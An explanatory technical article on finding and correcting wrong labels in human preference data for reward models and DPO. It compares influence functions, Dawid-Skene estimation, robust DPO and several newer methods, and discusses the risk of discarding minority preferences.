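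An influence function estimates how giving one training example slightly more weight would change a chosen result. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, chose the reward model's loss on a small set of trusted pairs, the validation set. For training pair i, the influence is:

influence(i) = −gᵥ · H⁻¹ · gᵢ

gᵢ is the gradient of the pair's loss, which shows how the loss changes when each of the model's parameters changes, and gᵥ is the gradient of the validation set's loss. H describes the curvature of the training loss. A positive influence means giving the pair more weight would raise the loss on the trusted pairs, so the label is suspect.

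Min and colleagues tested the method on 15,000 helpfulness pairs from HH-RLHF. In one experiment they flipped 6.56% of the labels to favour longer responses, and in another they flipped 4.17% to favour sycophantic ones, which flatter or agree with the user. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a flipped label is rated more suspicious than an unflipped one. Random guessing gives 0.5. Influence functions reached 0.8 for length and 0.711 for sycophancy, compared with about 0.6 for the other scoring methods.

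An AUC of 0.8 still leaves many false alarms. If the scores of flipped and unflipped labels follow bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that flags 20% of the unflipped labels catches about 64% of the flipped ones. In the length experiment, that cut-off would flag about 3,400 labels, of which about 630 would be flipped.

The researchers also applied the method to the original labels and had people check the 100 most suspicious pairs. The checkers found 47 mislabelled pairs, 38 correct ones and 15 ties. In a random sample of 100, they found 13 mislabelled pairs, 69 correct ones and 18 ties. The method therefore finds errors at a higher rate than random sampling, but more than half of the labels it ranked as most suspicious were not clearly wrong.

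Its success depended on a suitable validation set. To look for length bias, Min and colleagues used pairs in which the better response was also short, so they had already specified the kind of error to find. A general validation set worked less well, and one from HelpSteer2 reduced the AUC to 0.620. As few as 50 suitable pairs were enough for accurate detection, which makes the method practical for a developer who suspects a particular fault.

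Finding suspicious examples does not guarantee a better reward model. In *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025) applied the method to about 8,500 pairs of short summaries from OpenAI's Reddit data. Removing the 10% of pairs with the most harmful influence raised accuracy by 1.5%, but with only 1,000 test pairs, the gain was not statistically significant. They also trained the reward model without the original posts, so it could not check whether a summary was accurate.

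If the validation pairs come from the same faulty screen, influence functions will score labels that share the fault as helpful and flag the labels that contradict it. Trusted pairs from elsewhere avoid this, but the scores still cannot show that the whole file is reversed. Once training has fully converged, the gradients of all training examples add up to zero, and so do their influences, even if every label is wrong. The scores can therefore only rank examples against one another. The developer can detect a full reversal by testing the reward model on the trusted pairs, where its accuracy will be well below 50%.

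## Repairing the labels or correcting the training

If a developer knows what a fault did and which records it affected, a short script can often restore the correct labels. Otherwise the developer has to collect labels again or use a training method that tolerates wrong labels. Nobody appears to have published a test of these training methods on human preference data with a known interface fault. The experiments below used simulated flips, AI-generated labels or ordinary disagreement between annotators.

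### Reversing a known fault

If one version of the annotation software reversed every answer, the developer can swap the chosen and rejected responses in all records from that version. This produces exactly the file that a working version would have saved. The script that makes the swap should write to a new copy and mark the records it changed. Otherwise, a colleague who discovers the same fault later may swap them back.

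Correcting the labels doesn't correct models already trained on them. If the fault reversed every label, the developer can repair the reward model by changing the sign of its scores, but if it reversed only some, the developer has to retrain the reward model. In both cases, any language model trained on the faulty scores needs retraining.

A developer can also fully undo a reversed five-point scale. The one-point upward shift described earlier loses some information, because a stored 5 could have been a 4 or a 5. Both answers favour response B, so the developer can still recover which response every annotator preferred. The same is not true of UltraFeedback, where a stored 10 could have been a 1.

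### Which repairs the logs allow

The display log often determines whether a developer can recompute the labels or has to pay for new ones. If the export ignored the shuffled order, the developer can recompute every label from the clicks and a log of which response appeared in each slot. If the software saved only the random seed, running the same code on the same list of items should recreate the order. Without either record, the developer has to collect the labels again.

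No calculation can recover what annotators would have chosen if they had seen the hidden text. Suppose a text box cut off every response after 200 words, and 9,000 of a project's 30,000 pairs contained a longer response. The developer can keep the other 21,000 labels and collect 9,000 new ones after fixing the text box. Deleting the 9,000 pairs would be cheaper, but the reward model would have no human labels for responses longer than 200 words.

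If the interface showed annotators the wrong text and the log contains that text, the developer can attach the label to the texts the annotators actually compared. The pair is then valid training data, although it may not be the comparison the project wanted.

If the interface preselected the left-hand response, the developer can use a record of whether the annotator touched the control to identify the doubtful labels. A "right" label needed a deliberate click, so it is sound. An untouched "left" label could be a real preference or a hasty submission, so the developer has to collect it again. Deleting the untouched labels instead would introduce a new bias, because most of the remaining labels would favour the right-hand response.

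Position bias doesn't leave particular labels that a developer can identify as wrong, but a developer who logged the slots can estimate its average effect during training. The loss for each pair becomes:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) + s·b)

Here s is 1 if the chosen response was in the first slot and −1 if it was in the second. Training estimates the slot bonus b together with the scores, and the developer discards b afterwards. This works only if each model's responses appeared in both slots.

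### Estimating the errors of each software version

Sometimes a developer knows which version collected each label but not how each version changed the answers. If several versions collected labels for the same pairs, a method that Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979 can estimate those changes. They designed it for observers with unknown error rates, and it estimates an error matrix for each observer. This is a transition matrix with the true answers in its rows.

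Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, use the method on preference data with three possible answers: A is better, B is better, or a tie. The calculation starts with a rough guess of the true answers, such as the majority vote. It estimates each annotator's matrix from that guess, uses the matrices to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the results settle. For each pair, the probability that the true answer is t is proportional to:

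π(t) · C₁(t, label 1) · C₂(t, label 2) · …

π(t) is the estimated share of pairs whose true answer is t. C₁(t, label 1) is the probability that the first annotator gives the recorded label when t is true, and the other terms work in the same way. Each round fits the labels at least as well as the previous one, but the process can settle on a solution that isn't the best.

The formula doesn't require the labels to be grouped by person. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so Huang and colleagues used each annotation's place in the list as a substitute. A developer could group labels by software version instead, although no published study appears to have done so.

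Suppose three versions each collect one label for every pair. The labels from versions 1 and 2 are correct 80% of the time. Version 3 reverses its annotators' answers, so its labels are correct only 20% of the time. Starting from the majority vote, the method first estimates that version 3's labels are correct 48% of the time. The estimate falls to 32% in the second round and 26% in the third, and eventually approaches 20%.

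If versions 1 and 2 both recorded a pair as a win for A, and the two answers were equally likely to be better beforehand, there is a 94% probability that A is better. If version 3 recorded the same pair as a win for B, the probability rises to 98.5%, because that version usually records the opposite of the truth.

Ipeirotis, Provost and Wang (2010), in *Quality Management on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, make the same point with two workers who sort websites into pornographic and acceptable ones. One worker always gives the wrong answer, and the other calls every site pornographic. If half the sites are pornographic, the second worker is wrong only half the time. But the first worker's answers are more useful, because anyone who knows the worker's habit can reverse them and recover every correct label, while the second worker's answers contain no information. Ipeirotis and colleagues therefore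 judge workers by the errors that remain after correcting for such habits.

The Dawid-Skene method assumes that observers make their errors independently once the true answer is fixed. Labels collected through two software versions that cut off the same long responses would violate this assumption. The two sets of labels would match on many wrong answers, and the method would count each match as evidence that both were right.

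It also cannot detect a fault that reversed every label. In any solution, exchanging the two true answers for every pair and replacing each accuracy w with 1 − w leaves the probability of every recorded label unchanged, so a fully reversed dataset fits exactly as well as a correct one. The same ambiguity arises if two of the three versions are faulty. Starting from the majority vote, the method would identify the working version as the reversed one.

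A few trusted labels can show which solution is right. In the example with three versions, the correct solution would match about nine of ten trusted labels, while its mirror image would match about one.

### The robust DPO loss

A developer who cannot identify the wrong labels may still know roughly how many there are. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, propose a loss that corrects for random flips at a known rate e:

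robust loss = [(1 − e) · L(chosen, rejected) − e · L(rejected, chosen)] / (1 − 2e)

L(chosen, rejected) is the ordinary DPO loss on the pair as recorded, and L(rejected, chosen) is the loss on the same pair with its label reversed. Suppose e is 0.2 and the model correctly prefers A to B with a margin of 1.

| | A recorded as chosen | B recorded as chosen | Average when 20% of records are reversed |
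|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 0.31 | 1.31 | 0.51 |
| Robust loss | −0.02 | 1.65 | 0.31 |

The average robust loss is 0.31, the same as the ordinary loss on a correct record. The two are equal at every margin, so with enough data the model should learn the same preferences as it would from correct labels.

The formula also simplifies to the ordinary loss minus e / (1 − 2e) times the margin. Because of the extra term, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, even on pairs the model already ranks with near certainty. Correct and reversed records of similar pairs should offset this effect, but a large model that sees each pair only once could memorise the labels. At a flip rate of 0.45, the multiplier is 4.5, which makes the problem worse.

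Label smoothing, a simpler approach, adds the reversed loss instead of subtracting it, and stops raising the model's probability for the recorded winner once it reaches 1 − e. This makes the model less confident but doesn't remove the effect of the flipped labels.

*Provably Robust DPO* reports that the robust loss led to significantly higher win rates than ordinary DPO or label smoothing, including in a test of a 7-billion-parameter model judged by GPT-4. The proof assumes the developer knows the flip rate, which is rarely true outside simulations.

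### Why one average rate is not enough

Suppose a fault reverses every label for a task type that makes up 10% of the data, such as coding. The overall flip rate is then 10%, and a developer who measures it correctly might set the robust loss's flip rate, e, to 0.1. If the recorded preference for a response is q, training on the robust loss moves the model toward a preference of (q − e) / (1 − 2e).

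| | Coding | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| True preference for the better response | 80% | 80% |
| Recorded preference | 20% | 80% |
| After correction with the average rate | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| After correction with each task's own rate | 80% | 80% |

Using the average rate makes the coding preferences more wrong and exaggerates the preferences for other tasks, which had no errors to correct. If coding made up a third of the data, the formula would give −40% for coding and 140% elsewhere. No model can reach these values, so training would keep increasing the margins in both directions.

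In the last row, e is 1 for coding and 0 for the other tasks. With e = 1, the robust loss becomes L(rejected, chosen), which is the same as swapping the coding labels. The formula can therefore repair a concentrated fault, but only if the developer knows where it is.

### Flip rates that depend on the example

*When Human Preferences Flip* introduces a method called FA-DPO, which estimates a separate flip probability for each pair. The method calculates this probability from the lengths of the responses, how well the language model predicts them and the model's implicit scores. Training alternates between improving these estimates and improving the language model. If the estimated flip probability exceeds one half, the method trains the model toward the response recorded as rejected.

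The main experiments used AI-labelled data with patterned flips. A formula with randomly chosen weights gave each pair a flip probability based on the same kinds of features, and the researchers reversed the label of every pair whose probability exceeded 0.8. The table shows the pairwise accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter model on unflipped UltraFeedback labels.

| Labels flipped | Ordinary DPO | Robust DPO | FA-DPO |
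|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.2% | 70.1% | 73.1% |
| 10% | 61.8% | 65.9% | 67.2% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 61.7% | 69.8% |
| 30% | 55.4% | 56.9% | 71.0% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 47.7% | 70.8% |

Robust DPO helped at low flip rates but did worse than ordinary DPO at 40%. FA-DPO did better with 40% of labels flipped than with 10%, perhaps because a more common pattern is easier to learn. FA-DPO's advantage over ordinary DPO was smaller when an AI judge compared the models' writing. At 40% flips, FA-DPO won 69.8% of comparisons against the starting model, and ordinary DPO won 64.4%.

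This test suited FA-DPO because the simulated flips followed the same type of formula that the method fits. The researchers made the task harder by giving the method only the length features. But an interface fault is more likely to depend on the slot, task type or software version, which the features don't include. A developer could add them if the file recorded them.

The features also stay the same if the chosen and rejected responses swap places. The method can therefore learn that labels are unreliable when two responses differ greatly in length, but not that they are unreliable only when the shorter one is chosen. A text box that hides the end of long responses could cause that kind of error.

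The paper proves that the model will learn the correct preferences if the flip probabilities are right, and that the method will find the flip probabilities if the model's preferences are right. Neither result guarantees success when both are wrong at the start, because no one can tell reversed answers from a real preference from the labels alone.

### Estimating how reliable each label is

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, estimate the probability that each label is correct by combining the model's opinion with the annotator's record. If the model gives the recorded winner a probability p, and the annotator is right with probability η, then:

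probability that the label is correct = pη / [pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)]

If p is 0.27, a label from an annotator with a reliability of 0.9 has a 77% chance of being correct, while one from an annotator with a reliability of 0.2 has an 8% chance. The method trains on both possible labels, weighted by these probabilities, then sets each annotator's reliability to the average probability that their labels are correct.

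Grouping the labels by software version would let this method detect a version that reversed them, even if no pair was labelled in more than one version, because the method compares the labels with the model's preferences. Those preferences have to be mostly correct at the start. Cao and colleagues started from models that already followed instructions well, and warn that a badly misaligned model could cause the method to treat the wrong labels as reliable. The method also initially assumes that every annotator is right at least half the time.

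Most of their tests added no flips. On AI-labelled pairs, the method raised a Mistral model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 28.5% with ordinary DPO to 35.5%. These figures adjust for the AI judge's preference for long answers. The 35.5% result used a starting reliability of 0.9. Starting values of 0.55, 0.75 or 0.99 gave a win rate of only about 31%.

On MultiPref's labels from 227 human annotators, the method raised the win rate from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral and from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama 3. In a separate simulation, the researchers added errors to one of two annotators' labels. The annotators' estimated reliabilities closely followed their true reliabilities, as measured against GPT-4o's labels.

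Huang and colleagues' Dawid-Skene method, RGPO, removes pairs whose most likely true answer is a tie and gives more weight to pairs on which reliable annotators agree. They tested it on real disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, without adding label flips. On AlpacaEval 2, it raised the win rate of a Llama 3 model trained with DPO on MultiPref from 35.6% to 38.3%. The inferred labels alone gave 37.5% and the weights alone gave 35.8%, so most of the gain came from the labels.

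RGPO could weight pairs wrongly if a developer treated software versions as its sources. Its reliability score measures how often a source is right, so a version that reverses every answer gets a low score even though its labels are informative. If that version records the same winner as two working versions, its annotators preferred the other response, but RGPO would treat the pair as unanimous and give it the most weight. The developer should use the error matrices to find the reversed version and correct its labels before calculating weights.

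### Optimal transport and a few clean labels

Optimal transport is a mathematical way to match two sets of items with the smallest total penalty. Pan and colleagues' method, SelectiveRM, uses it to match the recorded ratings to a reward model's predictions. The penalty for a match is larger if the texts differ in meaning or the rating differs from the prediction. The developer chooses what share of the data to match, and the method leaves out the examples with the largest penalties, which often have ratings that contradict those of similar texts.

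In an artificial example, matching 60% of the data excluded every wrong rating. Pan and colleagues also report that SelectiveRM outperformed existing methods on several benchmarks. The approach depends on wrong ratings being unusual among similar texts, so, like confident learning, it is weak when a fault reverses most ratings for one task type.

CleanRM, a later method by Pan and colleagues, uses a small set of trusted ratings to avoid this problem. For each response, it estimates the probability μ that a good rating became a bad one and the probability ν that a bad rating became a good one. With good ratings recorded as 1 and bad ones as 0, it corrects each recorded rating r as follows:

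corrected rating = (r − ν) / (1 − μ − ν)

Suppose no good ratings change but 40% of bad ones become good. The correction leaves a recorded 1 at 1 and changes a recorded 0 to −0.67. A response that deserves a 0 then gets a corrected rating of −0.67 in 60% of cases and 1 in the other 40%, which averages to 0. CleanRM adjusts its estimates of μ and ν until the corrected ratings resemble the trusted ratings of similar responses, then trains the reward model with a loss based on the corrected ratings. If μ and ν are equal, that loss has the same form as robust DPO.

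Pan and colleagues report that CleanRM produced better reward models than other methods for noisy data, and that language models trained with those reward models also improved. The proof assumes that μ and ν add up to less than 1, which excludes a task type whose ratings are mostly reversed. The correction formula still works in that case. If μ and ν are both 1, it turns every 0 into a 1 and every 1 into a 0. A developer who suspects a reversal would therefore have to remove the restriction and obtain trusted ratings from every task type and software version that might be affected.

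### When flips depend on length

In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on HH-RLHF to compare training methods on preference labels flipped at random and on labels flipped according to response length. The length-dependent flips made shorter responses appear better, as a faulty screen might.

One of the methods was Dr. DPO, which Wu, Xie and colleagues designed to withstand wrong labels (*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, 2025). Another was the researchers' own method, GAPO, which briefly changes the model's parameters in the direction that most reduces the average margin in a batch of pairs. It then gives less weight in training to the pairs whose margins fall the most. The table shows accuracy on the test set.

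| Type and share of flips | Ordinary DPO | Dr. DPO | GAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 66.2% | 66.8% |
| Random, 20% | 62.9% | 64.2% | 64.9% |
| Random, 40% | 57.0% | 58.8% | 59.8% |
| By length, 10% | 51.7% | 62.1% | 63.3% |
| By length, 20% | 54.3% | 49.2% | 58.3% |
| By length, 30% | 54.3% | 48.3% | 56.6% |
| By length, 40% | 52.0% | 44.9% | 52.0% |

Dr. DPO did better than ordinary DPO at every rate of random flips, but worse once length-dependent flips reached 20%. It then ranked fewer than 50% of test pairs correctly. This is plausibly because Dr. DPO gives less weight to labels that contradict the model. Once the model has learned to prefer short responses, Dr. DPO would give less weight to correct labels that favor long ones.

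Ordinary DPO scored lower with 10% length-dependent flips than with 20%, which suggests that some differences are due to chance. Chance is less likely to explain the fall in Dr. DPO's accuracy from 62.1% to 44.9%. GAPO kept its lead up to 30% but tied with ordinary DPO at 40%.

GAPO did not identify wrong labels precisely either. In a test with 20% random flips, 30.1% of the labels were wrong in the fifth of pairs with the least weight, compared with 16.9% in the fifth with the most weight. These results show that success on random flips can be a poor guide to performance on patterned flips, but they don't show that GAPO would work on a real interface fault.

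### Errors and minority preferences

A method that corrects unusual labels can also remove the preferences of people who disagree with the majority. Suppose 80% of people prefer detailed answers, 20% prefer short ones, and the software recorded every choice correctly. A developer who mistakes the disagreement for a 20% flip rate and uses robust DPO would train the model as if (0.8 − 0.2) / 0.6, or 100%, of people preferred detailed answers.

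The Dawid-Skene method can even count a minority's votes for the other side. If 80 annotators always choose the detailed answer and 20 always choose the short one, the method will estimate that the 20 are always wrong and treat each of their votes for a short answer as evidence that the detailed answer is better. From the labels alone, it cannot distinguish these people from annotators whose software reverses their answers.

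Applying the method to software versions reduces this risk if the developer assigned annotators to versions at random, because each version's annotators then have roughly the same mix of tastes. A working version would record 20% of choices for short answers, and a reversed version would record 80%. Swapping the labels from the reversed version restores the original split. The developer can then train on the annotators' individual choices. Training only on the inferred true answers would still remove the minority view.

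Some methods define noise in a way that assumes a single correct answer. Pan and colleagues illustrate CleanRM with a practical response and a more empathetic one. They describe both as appropriate but assume that the practical response is the true preference, so labels from annotators who value empathy more would count as noise. Huang and colleagues say that their inferred preference is a statistical summary and does not imply that only one answer is right. Even so, RGPO increased the share of MultiPref pairs classified as ties from 12% to 29%, then left those pairs out of training. Some were probably too ambiguous to be useful, but others may have reflected a real difference in taste.

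A low reliability score is also weak evidence against a particular annotator. Huang and colleagues found that the lowest scores in MultiPref belonged mainly to people who had labelled too few pairs for a stable estimate.

The benchmark gains do not show whether these methods discard legitimate preferences. On AlpacaEval 2, a model can score higher by matching the AI judge's preferences more closely, even if it serves some users worse. To check, a developer could have people from different groups compare the models trained with and without the correction.

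Reversing a documented software fault is much less risky because it restores what each annotator chose, including unpopular choices. When the only evidence of an error is that a label disagrees with a model or with other annotators, the developer should ask people to judge a sample of those pairs again on a working screen. The screen should let them answer that both responses are good or that the choice depends on the user. If the second judgements often support the original labels, the automatic correction is removing preferences as well as errors.
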